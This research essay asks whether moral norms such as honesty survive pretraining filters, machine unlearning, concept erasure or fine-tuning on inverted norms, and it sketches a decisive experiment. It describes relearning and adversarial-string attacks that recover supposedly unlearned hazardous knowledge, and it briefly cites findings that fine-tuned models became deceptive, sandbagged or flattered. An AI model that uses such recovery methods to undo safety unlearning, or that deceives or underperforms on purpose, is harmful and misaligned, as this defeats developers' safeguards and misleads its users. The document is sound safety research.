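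Few people writing in English still defended slavery by 1913, and most of TypewriterLM's text comes from the century in which slavery's defenders lost. A model with that cutoff has had plenty of chances to learn that slavery is wrong. Talkie's text also includes a decade in which American women voted. A cutoff mostly changes how common these norms are in the corpus and seldom removes them entirely. This fits the way "slavery" gradually moves towards the vice words in embeddings from successive decades.

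An earlier cutoff would exclude more abolitionist writing but leave much less text. Most of TypewriterLM's corpus dates from after 1800, so a cutoff of 1750 would discard nearly all of it, and a model trained on the rest might be too weak to judge anything.

The surviving text also does not show how common a norm was among the people of the time. Yakura and colleagues note that it over-represents people who could write and publish, so it contains far more about slavery by owners, travellers and clergymen than by slaves. Later generations have also influenced what survives, because people keep what they care about. Evans calls this a "shadow of the future" on old data. Libraries may have been more likely to preserve and reprint the work of a famous abolitionist than a reply by a forgotten merchant. If so, even a corpus in which every text was correctly dated would lean towards the side that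 won.

A model trained on writing both for and against slavery may not express a consistent view of it. *Chronologic* (2026) introduces a test of whether models can answer as, say, an Indian historian of the 1920s would, and raises the possibility that a model trained on old text would still struggle to speak from a single point of view. A question about slavery might draw a defense of it if phrased like a planter's letter, but a condemnation if phrased like a sermon.

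A cutoff removes more of the evidence for a norm when the norm's vocabulary is recent. The phrase "sexual harassment" dates from the 1970s, so a clean corpus from before 1931 contains neither the phrase nor the laws and training courses that use it. But the cutoff removes only evidence that uses the modern name. The corpus still contains *Pamela*, Samuel Richardson's 1740 novel in which a wealthy man torments his maidservant with his advances. If talkie condemned a manager who pestered a typist, the experimenter would have to decide whether novels like this count as direct evidence of the norm.

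### Old text on top of a modern model

Training from scratch is expensive, and there is little old text to train on, so some researchers start from a modern model instead. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and trained them further on historical text. They made one model of each size for every century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, 18 in all. They then fine-tuned the models on example conversations chosen to contain no moral preferences or references to any period.

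ProgressGym aims to help AI systems keep up with moral change, so that today's values don't become fixed. It compares centuries by asking its models 5,104 questions and summarising the answers as scores on 19 dimensions, such as how a model chooses between conflicting moral rules. One of its benchmark tasks is to predict the values of later centuries from those of earlier ones.

This design can't show what views a model would express if it had never been trained on text containing modern values. Llama 3 was trained on text about abolition, women's suffrage and the end of empire before any of the historical training. If a model built from it seemed to predict the abolition of slavery from eighteenth-century text, the prediction might only come from that earlier training.

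Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that it is hard to make a modern model write convincing period prose. Giving OpenAI's GPT-4o up to 20 examples of prose from around 1910 didn't make its style match the period. Fine-tuning a smaller OpenAI model on about 200 passages worked better. Experts asked to pick the genuine passage from a set of four chose it 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's version 30% of the time. Qiu and colleagues used far more historical text, so their models may be more convincing.

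A convincing style wouldn't show what the model had retained. Underwood and colleagues first asked experts whether each answer was plausible for 1914. The experts found this difficult, partly because they had to decide how ethnocentric a writer of that year should sound. A relearning test would be more informative. If one of the eighteenth-century models returned to modern views on slavery after a handful of modern examples, and a model trained only on eighteenth-century text needed thousands, the first had probably retained those views.

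## Removing a value after training, and audits of unlearning

Training a modern model further on old text may only hide its modern views. Unlearning may have the same problem, because it also starts from a trained model. Unlearning takes much less compute than retraining, so it would be an attractive way to remove a value if it worked.

### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

In unlearning research, the forget set is the text a model should forget, and the retain set is the rest of its training text. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes three goals that are all called unlearning. Exact unlearning has to produce a model equivalent to one trained only on the retain set. Approximate unlearning reduces the statistical influence of the forget set without guaranteeing that none is left. Heuristic unlearning trains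 the model to refuse to produce the unwanted content.

In symbols, the exact goal is

*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) ≈ *A*(*D* − *F*)

where *D* is the whole corpus, *F* is the forget set, *A* is the training procedure and *U* is the unlearning method. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights, so the sign ≈ means that nobody could tell from a finished model which of the two procedures had produced it.

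The right-hand side is a model trained on the corpus with exactly *F* filtered out. Even perfect unlearning therefore achieves no more than perfect filtering. Suppose the forget set contains every condemnation of lying, but the stories and apologies in the retain set still teach that lying is wrong. A model retrained on the retain set would condemn lying, so a perfectly unlearned model must condemn it too. An unlearning method that made the model indifferent to lying would miss the exact goal by removing too much.

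Bogen and colleagues describe an image generator, CommonCanvas, that has the same problem. It can draw Mickey Mouse on request, even though its training data showed him only in personal photographs and included none of the copyrighted pictures.

Under a stricter definition of unlearning for single facts, the altered weights should contain no information about the answer. Formally, the mutual information *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) between the altered weights *U*(*θ*) and the answer *Y* should be zero. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) illustrates this with the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

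Deeb and Roger apply this only to facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge. The norm against lying can be guessed. If people approved of lying, contracts, courtrooms and marriages would be different as well as sermons, and so would most of the retain set.

### Three ways to make a model forget

The bluntest method runs training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the loss, which is the model's error in predicting text, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set. Because this can damage everything else the model has learned, developers usually add a term for the retain set and minimise the total:

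Loss = −*L*(forget) + *α* *L*(retain)

A larger *α* protects more of the model's other knowledge but weakens the forgetting.

Representation misdirection, or RMU, trains some of the model's layers to produce disturbed internal activity when the model reads text like the forget set, and to leave their activity unchanged for other text. Deeb and Roger found that RMU did better than raising the loss when the forget set was related to the tested facts but didn't necessarily contain them. This would be useful for removing a norm, since nobody can list every passage that condemns lying.

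Negative preference optimization, or NPO, adapts a method for training models on preferred and rejected answers, but uses only the rejected ones. For each passage in the forget set, it minimises

(2/*β*) log(1 + (*P*/*P*₀)^*β*)

where *P* is the probability that the current model assigns to the passage and *P*₀ is the probability that the original model assigned to it. As *P* falls, this quantity approaches zero and the pressure on the weights eases, whereas gradient ascent keeps pushing. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, set *β* to 0.1. With that value, the pressure drops to about a fifth of its initial strength once the passage is ten billion times less probable. That sounds extreme, but in a passage of 100 tokens it only requires each token to become about 20% less probable.

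### Forgetting invented authors

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tests six unlearning methods on a benchmark of 200 invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs about each. The researchers fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

Four of the methods change the model's weights: NPO, RMU, SimNPO (a simplified NPO), and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers. The other two add material to the prompt without changing the weights.

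The standard measure, forget quality, compares the altered model's behaviour on questions about the forgotten authors with that of a model trained only on the remaining authors. A score near 1 means the two models behave alike. The prompt-based methods scored 0.27 and 0.41 with two authors to forget, and close to zero with twenty. Gupta and colleagues therefore used only the other four methods in a harder test on the 40 questions about two forgotten authors.

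In the harder test, a second language model rewrote each question in eight styles and revised the versions that failed. A third model scored every response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a recovery.

| Method | Forget quality | Responses counted as recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
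| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | not applicable | 87.5% |

SimNPO's results almost perfectly matched those of a model never trained on the two authors by the standard measure, but it did only about 13 points better than no unlearning on the rewritten questions.

The models probably remembered less than these recovery rates suggest. When one of the researchers checked ten responses by hand, the automatic verdict was right for seven. In one of the errors, the model said that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist. They were a florist and a game developer, but the answer passed with a score of 0.739. A model that had never trained on these authors would also invent plausible parents, and would sometimes pass. Gupta and colleagues compared their results with the model before unlearning, not with one that had never trained on the authors, so it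 is unclear how much of the 75% is memory.

In the paper's main example, a SimNPO model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anybody could guess from the name. But an NPO model also reproduced, word for word, a long sentence that was too specific to guess, about how his father's artistic skills and his mother's sociological expertise had shaped another author's style.

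Plain translations of the questions into seven languages recovered much less. About 3% of responses (33 of 1,116) counted as leaks, though the researchers used a different measure, based on shared wording. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), however, reports that unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

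Deeb and Roger designed a test that better distinguishes hidden knowledge from absent knowledge. They took unrelated facts, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century, and trained a model to forget them all. Then they retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. If the facts are unrelated, any improvement on the test must come from undoing a general suppression of such facts, because the retraining can't teach the model the facts in the test.

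They ran this mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, retraining on 628 facts and testing on 157. They tried raising the loss, RMU, and training the model on wrong answers, and adjusted each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. They report a recovery rate, which is the altered model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

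For facts learned in pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. This somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because the questions were multiple choice and guessing earns some points. If the original model scored 60% and guessing scored 25%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, which is still about four fifths of the original margin over guessing. Strengthening RMU until accuracy on other material fell to 25% didn't prevent the recovery.

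The results differed for facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning, which were random birth years for invented people. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birth years scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so these two methods had removed nearly everything the test could detect. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse.

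This difference matters for removing a value because models already have the norm against lying after pretraining. Benchmarks that test facts about invented authors, which models have to learn through fine-tuning, may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it would be on a norm.

Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect knowledge they knew a model still had. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it forget some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. The test could still miss facts that an unlearning method had hidden one by one in different parts of a model.

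The test also needs facts that are unrelated to one another, which Deeb and Roger say rules out testing a capability such as coding. A norm has the same problem. Condemnations of lying are related, so retraining a model on four fifths of them would teach it the norm.

### When a recovery test teaches the answer

Feng and colleagues summarise another 2024 audit, by Łucki and colleagues, in which a model scored 64.4% on questions about hazardous biology before unlearning with RMU and 29.9% afterwards. Fine-tuning the model on five examples from the retain set raised its score to 62.4%. Five harmless examples can hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the model must have kept most of those answers.

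Feng and colleagues warn that other recoveries are harder to interpret. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the same 200 invented authors and fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on up to 500 of the questions. Phi-1.5 came out before the authors were invented, but its accuracy still rose significantly on questions about authors it hadn't trained on. It must have learned some pattern in how the questions and answers were written. An auditor who saw that rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for recovered knowledge.

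Feng and colleagues raise a similar objection to tests that search automatically for a string of text that brings back lost answers. Łucki and colleagues used strings of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, and such a string can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. Specifying the right option for 55% of 1,300 four-way questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain the answers it appeared to recover. To show that this can happen, Feng and colleagues fitted a string to a model that had memorised the test. Adding that string to the questions raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

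Failure to recover removed knowledge can be just as misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that relearning raised accuracy on hazardous topics by 27 percentage points after RMU and by 30 after a variant of it. Some models recovered very little, but only because unlearning had severely damaged their general behaviour. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) used generated harmless questions to find damage that ordinary benchmarks miss. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical responses to 98.7% of questions that the original model could answer.

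Newer methods do somewhat better. The method in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reduces how much accuracy models regain in Deeb and Roger's test, even when the models compared had forgotten equally well beforehand. Auditors have also started to examine models' internal representations. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measures how much information about the forgotten material remains there, and this measure's correlation with the success of recovery attacks ranges from 0.45 to 0.71. But the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that nobody can yet certify true removal for any unlearning method in use.

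### Facts that follow from other facts

The audits above mostly use facts that can't be deduced from other facts. Wu and colleagues studied facts that a model could deduce from what it retains. If a model forgets that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross but still knows that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Wyatt's father, anyone who extracts those two facts can deduce the forgotten one. Under the rules of this invented family, properly forgetting that Wyatt is Camila's child therefore requires forgetting at least one of the other two facts as well.

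The exact definition of unlearning doesn't require this. If the forget set contains only the sentence about Camila's child, a retrained model would keep the other two facts, and a perfect method should too. Wu and colleagues propose a stricter goal, deep unlearning, in which the target can't be deduced from the retained facts.

To test it, they invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules of deduction, such as that a husband's child is also the wife's. They fine-tuned four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on these facts, then used four methods to try to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time. For each target relationship, they worked out minimal sets of facts whose removal would prevent the model from deducing it. Recall is the share of such a set that the model forgot, using the set that gives the highest share. Accuracy is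 the share of facts outside that set that the model kept.

Gradient ascent could remove the target relationship alone with little damage, but no method reached 80% on both recall and accuracy. The best combination with recall of at least 80% kept 77% of the other facts the model had learned about these people, even though the target was a single relationship. Most of the lost facts were other family relationships, while biographical facts such as jobs and birthplaces survived better. Even with 80% recall, it may still be possible to deduce the target from the facts that remain.

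*Making LLMs Truly Forget*, a 2026 successor, describes the task as working backwards from the target to find which supporting facts to cut. It also points out that standard benchmarks don't test whether a model can use related knowledge to reconstruct what it has forgotten.

Working backwards from a norm to the premises that support it would be much harder. Family relationships follow clear rules, but nobody has a list of the premises from which a reader concludes that lying is wrong. One might be that people act on what they hear, and another that it is wrong to harm someone who trusts you. Removing the first would leave a model unable to understand conversation, while removing the second would also remove the norms against breaking promises and cheating a business partner. The damage to neighbouring facts in Wu and colleagues' experiment suggests that these related norms would be damaged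 first.

### Erasing a direction

Concept erasure is more surgical than retraining a model to forget. A researcher finds a direction *v* in the model's internal space that corresponds to a concept, scales it to length one, and replaces each vector *x* with

*x* − (*x* · *v*)*v*

The new vector has no component along *v*, so measuring along that direction no longer reveals anything about the concept.

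The best-known evidence on what removal leaves behind concerns gender in word embeddings. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues identified a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she", then removed it from words that should be neutral, including occupation names. By their measure, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he".

Gonen and Goldberg tested the corrected embeddings in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender in the original embeddings and used a program to divide the 1,000 corrected vectors into two groups by similarity, without gender labels. The groups matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction. Words such as "nurse" had lost their link to "she" but were still close to other supposedly neutral words that people associate with women, such as "receptionist".

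A norm could survive erasure in the same way. After a researcher erases the direction that separates honest from dishonest conduct, "lie" might still be close to "swindle", "betray" and "cheat", and a model could still treat lying like those other acts. This is consistent with Liga and colleagues' experiment, in which removing a moral direction barely weakened moral preferences. Later erasure methods remove many directions, and some guarantee that no linear classifier can recover the concept, but a language model isn't limited to linear classification.

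### Training a model on inverted norms

Kiehne, Kroll and Balke (2022), at the Technical University of Braunschweig, tried to replace norms instead of erasing them. In *Contextualizing Language Models for Norms Diverging from Social Majority*, they started with Moral Stories, a collection in which American crowdworkers wrote norms and actions that follow or break them. They generated an opposite for each norm, so that "It's rude to laugh at others" might become "It's nice to laugh at others", and swapped the labels on the actions. Given a norm and an action, a model had to decide whether the action was moral by that norm.

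The seven models learned the inverted norms almost as well as the originals. ALBERT, the most accurate, scored 94.2% when fine-tuned on the original norms and 93.0% on the inverted ones. The human disapproval expressed in the pretraining text gave the original norms an advantage of only 1.2 percentage points.

However, the models did not just apply the norm given in each question. The ALBERT model trained on inverted norms scored only 27.8% when tested with the original norms, well below the 50% expected from guessing. It had apparently learned to call certain actions good, and it kept doing so even when the norm in the question implied they were bad.

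Pretraining still mattered when the researchers mixed original, inverted and optional norms (such as "It's okay to laugh at others"). Pretrained models learned to handle the mixture, and ALBERT reached 92.8%. The same models with random starting weights gave the most common answer every time, although longer training might have helped them. To learn an inverted norm, a model seems to use what it learned in pretraining about the conduct itself, so inversion is poor evidence that the model has forgotten anything.

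In a follow-up study, *Analyzing Effects of Learning Downstream Tasks on Moral Bias*, Kiehne, Ljapunov and colleagues (2024) examined what happened to the old norms. They turned about 12,000 norms into 108,000 unfinished sentences, using nine wordings for each norm. They compared the total probability a model gave to positive words with the total it gave to negative ones, and counted how often the result agreed with the crowdworkers. They tested 15 models this way before and after fine-tuning on several tasks, including the inverted norms and little-SWAG, a task about everyday situations that has little to do with morality.

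| Model | Before | After inverted norms | After little-SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 83.8% | 89.1% | 81.5% |
| ALBERT | 85.8% | 80.2% | 87.9% |
| LLaMA 7B | 78.5% | 78.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-2 | 79.2% | 34.6% | 67.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 86.8% | 34.1% | 57.5% |
| Average of all 15 | 77.5% | 63.8% | 66.5% |

The two GPT-2 models largely adopted the inverted norms. RoBERTa learned to classify actions by those norms, but its agreement with the original norms rose. In a longer run, that agreement fell to 77.5% after five passes through the inverted data and stayed there for another fifteen. Kiehne and colleagues suspect that the inverted norms are worded so much like the originals that some models benefit from the familiar form and ignore the reversed meaning.

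On average, training on inverted norms lowered agreement by 13.7 points, and training on the unrelated little-SWAG dataset lowered it by 11. Much of the apparent loss of a norm may therefore be an effect of fine-tuning on any data. A researcher who claims to have removed honesty from a model would need to show that training on irrelevant data doesn't have the same effect.

The answers also depended on the wording. After fine-tuning on a new task, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo gave opposite verdicts on 76.7% of the norms when the wording changed from, for example, "Stealing from others" to "If I were stealing from others". Two auditors who each tried a different wording could therefore disagree about whether a norm was gone.

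All these models are small and old by current standards, and neither study included a relearning test. The GPT-2 models that went against the crowdworkers' norms might have followed them again after training on a few ordinary examples.

### What failed audits mean for filtering

If a model recovers material it was supposed to have unlearned, and the auditor can rule out having taught it again, the unlearning method failed to remove that material from the weights. This failure is not evidence against filtering, because a model trained on filtered text never learned what the filter removed. That is probably why O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted relearning for so long.

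Most of these failures also don't show that the rest of a corpus implies a norm. RMU failed to remove random birth years too, though no other text implies them. Wu and colleagues' experiment is more relevant because their target facts followed from other facts, but their models had been trained on the targets as well as the supporting facts.

Successful unlearning would be equally hard to interpret. With enough unlearning training, a model might stop condemning lies even though it had learned to condemn them from the rest of its training text. That might satisfy a developer, but an experimenter would still have to train a model on the remaining text to find out what a model learns from it.

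## What a decisive test on one norm would need

Six searches of arXiv, the preprint server where much AI research first appears, found no study that pretrained a model on text without one specific moral norm. The searches didn't cover blogs or forums, so someone may have described such an attempt there. In the closest experiment, Tice and colleagues filtered out a subject, AI, rather than a norm. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) suggests that filtering probably shapes models' moral intuitions far more than researchers have recognised, but only as an implication of other results.

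An experimenter could take most of the design from existing work on grammar and facts, but choosing a norm whose survival would be informative is harder.

### Which norm to start with

Sindlinger and colleagues set two conditions, that a filter can find the target and that particular examples teach it. Lying meets neither, while the rule about passing the port to the left meets both. But the port can only go left or right, so a model that knows nothing about the rule will guess correctly half the time. An experimenter would need about thirty such arbitrary conventions and would count how many the model still knows after filtering.

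A dietary taboo falls in between. Most people in Britain and the United States won't eat horse, and a filter could find most of the direct evidence by looking for "horsemeat", "horseflesh" and a few recipes and scandals. The rest of the corpus might still imply the taboo, because it contains *Black Beauty*, descriptions of named racehorses and owners who grieve for them, and plenty of evidence that people don't eat animals they treat as companions. Nobody knows whether a model would infer the taboo from this evidence.

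The taboo on eating horse meat is a better first target than the norm against lying because the filter has a fair chance of working on it, so a surviving taboo would be informative. The arbitrary conventions can go through the same procedure as a check. Nothing else in the corpus implies them, so if they survive too, the procedure is failing to remove all the relevant text. Lying should come last, when the experimenter knows how the method behaves on easier targets.

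### A version that already exists for facts

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) used much of the necessary design in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* to test whether models carry facts from one language into another. They took a model with 572 million parameters that had learned only English and trained it on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They removed the Persian evidence for 500 facts in several ways, then asked about those facts in Persian, with four plausible wrong answers for each.

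| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0% | 46.6% |
| Without sentences naming both halves of a fact | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence naming the fact's subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| With those sentences replaced by neutral ones | 8.09% | 28.0% |
| Without a similar amount of random text | 7.79% | 47.2% |

The English model scored 26.0% before it had any Persian training, so that is a more realistic floor than the 20% expected from guessing.

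Removing random text did no harm, which shows that the losses came from missing evidence, not a smaller corpus. The narrow filter produced less than half the drop of the broad one. Oji and colleagues think this is because a fact can be split across sentences, with Einstein named in one and Princeton, where he died, in the next. A lie and the verdict on it can be split in the same way.

### The models to train

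For a norm, the experimenter would train eight sets of models.

| Training text | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Full corpus | Check that a model of this size learns the norm at all |
| Direct evidence removed | See whether the norm survives |
| Direct evidence removed, then 1% of it put back | Measure the effect of a small leak |
| Direct evidence removed, then 10% of it put back | Measure the effect of a larger leak |
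| Direct and influential indirect evidence removed | See whether the rest of the text supports the norm |
| Random text removed, as much as the direct evidence | Control for the lost text |
| Random text removed, as much as both kinds of evidence | Control for the larger loss |
| Direct evidence removed, invented norms added | Measure how much text a new norm needs |

The random text removed as a control has to resemble what the filter removes. Dai and colleagues matched sentences by length and word frequency, which is enough for testing grammar. A filter for lying would remove a lot of fiction, so the control corpus should lose the same amount of fiction. Otherwise, the comparison will partly measure the effect of training on less fiction. The experimenter should also bring every reduced corpus back to full size by repeating some of the remaining text, as Tice and colleagues did.

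To find the influential indirect evidence, the experimenter could score each remaining passage by how much it favours the honest car sale over the dishonest one. Sindlinger and colleagues tested such rankings on cases where the right answer is known. Of the ten highest-ranked sentences, as many as 86% contained the target for "There are few cars", but only 30% did for "himself", and at most 35% did for facts. Many of the others were more loosely relevant. Even so, a ranking this uneven would find only some of the indirect evidence for a norm. If the norm survived after that evidence was removed, the indirect evidence that the ranking missed could still be responsible.

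### Invented norms

An invented norm lets an experimenter measure how much text a model needs to learn it, because the experimenter wrote all the text about it. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 "silly norms" for a similar reason. One requires a model to write "brimble" instead of "because", which a model must have learned during the experiment. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) instead alters real norms, for example by replacing "seniors" with "children" in "Pay respect to seniors in all situations". Neither kind is quite right for this test, because the silly norms are rules about writing rather than moral values, and a model will already have learned about respecting seniors from other text.

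A better candidate would be a rule about conduct that no existing text mentions, such as that it is shameful to whistle while carrying bread. Some passages could state the rule outright, and others could be stories in which neighbours stop greeting a man who whistles while carrying his bread home. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a way to write such stories in bulk. A language model first writes a dialogue in which one type of character has a distinctive trait, then adds narration around it. *TF1-EN-3M* (2025) contains three million generated fables, so quantity isn't an obstacle. But fables usually end by stating the moral, and the experimenter would have to cut that line to test whether the story alone can teach the norm.

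One model can learn many unrelated norms at once. The experimenter could invent forty, divide them into four groups of ten, and vary the number of passages per norm: 100 in the first group, 1,000 in the second, 10,000 in the third and 100,000 in the fourth. That comes to about 1.1 million passages in a single corpus.

Half of the invented norms should have some support in ordinary morality, such as a rule against leaving a heavy gate for the next person to lift. The other half should have none, such as a rule against whistling near bread. A model may need far fewer passages to learn that lying is wrong than to learn that whistling near bread is, because much of what people write on other subjects also makes lying seem wrong. Comparing the two kinds would show roughly how much that support helps.

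The experimenter can't take these figures from another model. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B became clearly more deceptive when 2% of its fine-tuning data was misaligned, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only at about 30%.

### Deleting passages or rewriting them

Deleting passages that condemn lying is simple, but it would remove much of what people write about each other. Rewriting them could keep the story and take out the condemnation. For example, "He told her the flat had gone, and she never forgave him" would become "He told her the flat had gone, and she went home".

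In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced names with labels such as PERSON184 in corpora of up to 20 billion tokens, so that models would rely on the text they are given instead of remembered facts. They estimate from 50 documents read by hand that they caught about 87% of the names. Descriptions such as "the 44th President" can also identify a person without a name. The models still scored near chance on factual questions asked without supporting text. But Cohen and colleagues normally disguise the names in test questions too, and a question about where PERSON184 was born can't be answered without supporting text. If they disguised the names in this test, the low scores don't show that the models learned nothing from the leaked names.

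Rewriting can also do more than remove evidence. In the Persian experiment, replacing sentences about a person with neutral ones lowered the score further than deleting them, from 32.4% to 28.0%. Oji and colleagues suggest that the neutral sentences may have weakened what the model knew from English, or that the repetition may have done harm.

This side effect could ruin an experiment on a norm. Novels rewritten so that people stay calm when they discover lies could teach a model that nobody minds lying. Deletion removes the reactions without adding calm ones, which is closer to what the experimenter wants. Rewriting is still worth trying on small models, because a norm that survived both treatments would be harder to explain away.

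### Measuring each kind of removal

The experimenter should test base models first, since post-training could restore the norm. The four meanings of removal need separate tests.

The experimenter can test whether a model can state the norm by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to approving and disapproving endings to "Telling lies is". This test should use many wordings because the result from a single one can be misleading.

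We can test whether the model has learned that people hold the norm by having it predict how they react when someone breaks it. In the story about the brother's invented illness, it should predict that the sister will be angry when she learns the truth. She might also be angry about the worry he caused, so each story needs a matching version without the lie. In this story's version, the brother honestly misreads a test result and worries her just as much. The measure is how much more anger the model predicts in the version with the lie.

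For judgment, the experimenter can use pairs like the two car sales. Some pairs should include a harmless lie or a harmful honest answer, because a model might otherwise prefer honesty only for its results. The experimenter should also include pairs about theft, cruelty and manners, because a model that has lost its preference on every kind of pair is probably just worse overall. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* provides ready-made pairs for etiquette and prudence.

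Direct prompting can make a norm seem absent from a base model when it isn't. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tried a method that uses no human labels. It gives each case a provisional label, such as "true" or "false" for the claim that an act was wrong, and looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

Score = Σᵢ log *P*(labelᵢ | caseᵢ, all the other cases and their labels) − penalty for contradictions

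Here *P* is the probability that the base model assigns to a label given the other labelled cases. The search starts with a few random labels, then proposes changes one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, so that it doesn't get stuck. Labels that fit a pattern the model already recognises make one another more predictable.

On 2,024 everyday moral judgments, this method agreed with people at least 81% of the time for all four base models. Simply asking Llama 3.1 8B gave results only slightly better than chance. An experimenter who only asked the model might have concluded that it had no moral knowledge to remove.

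Alizadeh and colleagues point out that the method works only when the concept is prominent in the model, so a low score on lying could mean that the norm is faint rather than gone. Running the method on theft as well would help, since the filter leaves most of that norm alone. A model without the norm against lying could still distinguish the half of the stories that contain a lie and give them all the same label. That label should be about as likely to be "acceptable" as "wrong", so the experimenter should repeat the search from many random starts and check whether the lies get the same label every time.

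Action is the hardest to test, because a base model that continues a salesman's speech is predicting what a salesman would say. To test the model's own conduct, the experimenter would have to turn it into an assistant without teaching it honesty. Post-training often uses a reward model, which scores answers and is built from a pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* finds that values carry over from pretraining, so the experimenter would have to build the reward model from filtered text too. The categories in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, which include flattery, deliberate underperformance and strategic deception, would then give a broader test than the car sale.

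Finally, the experimenter should fine-tune the filtered models on condemnations of lying and count how many passages it takes to match the full-corpus model. To interpret that count, the experimenter should compare it with the count for a comparable invented norm that the model never encountered in training. If lying takes a tenth as many passages, something in the filtered corpus made the norm easier to learn, though the test can't show whether it was evidence the filter missed or indirect evidence.

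### Telling a leak from an inference

Suppose a model still prefers the honest sale after the filter has removed 10 million documents from a corpus of 500 million. The experimenter first needs an upper limit on what the filter missed. If people read 30,000 random documents from the remaining text and find no direct evidence, the experimenter can be 95% confident that at most about 1 in 10,000 of the remaining documents contains any. The filter could still have missed nearly 50,000 documents, or more if the readers overlooked some.

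Training models with some of the removed documents put back tests whether a leak of that size matters. Putting back one per cent means adding 100,000 documents, twice the limit. If this clearly strengthens the norm, a leak could explain why the norm survived. If it makes no difference, a leak is a less likely explanation.

A model might learn all it can from the first 10,000 passages. The leak would then already have taught it the norm, so adding 100,000 more would change nothing, and the result would look the same as if the model had inferred the norm from indirect evidence. The invented norms help rule this out. If even those that ordinary morality supports are still getting stronger between 10,000 and 100,000 passages, 50,000 missed documents probably haven't taught the model all it can learn.

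Another way to check whether a filter missed anything is to test facts that the model couldn't infer from its other knowledge. Oji and colleagues looked at facts that their model got wrong in English, so it had no knowledge to carry over to Persian. It answered 30.1% of these correctly in Persian with the narrow filter and 24.4% with the broad one, compared with 24.1% for the model without Persian training. The narrow filter had evidently left some Persian evidence behind.

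For lying, the equivalent is folklore that a model couldn't work out by reasoning about trust, such as that "Liar, liar" continues with "pants on fire", or that children cross their fingers behind their backs to excuse a fib. If a filtered model can complete the phrase or explain the gesture, its training text included material the filter should have caught. Failing to do so wouldn't rule out subtler condemnations in the training text, since set phrases are easy to filter.

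The last step is to remove the influential indirect evidence. If this weakens the norm much more than removing matched random text does, that evidence was supporting the norm. People should read a sample of the removed text, in case the ranking has mostly found direct evidence that the filter missed. If the norm fades towards chance as the direct evidence runs out, and this last step doesn't weaken it further, the model probably learned it from direct statements.

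### What it would cost

Each training run by Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that completed rentals in mid-October cost $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. At those rates, one run would cost about $54,800 to $70,600.

Training runs vary by chance, so each kind of model needs to be trained several times. Dai and colleagues trained five of each, and gave the models in each comparison the same starting weights and text order. If filtering made no difference, the filtered model would do worse in all five comparisons in only one of 32 experiments. With four comparisons, that would happen in one of 16, which many researchers would consider too weak as evidence.

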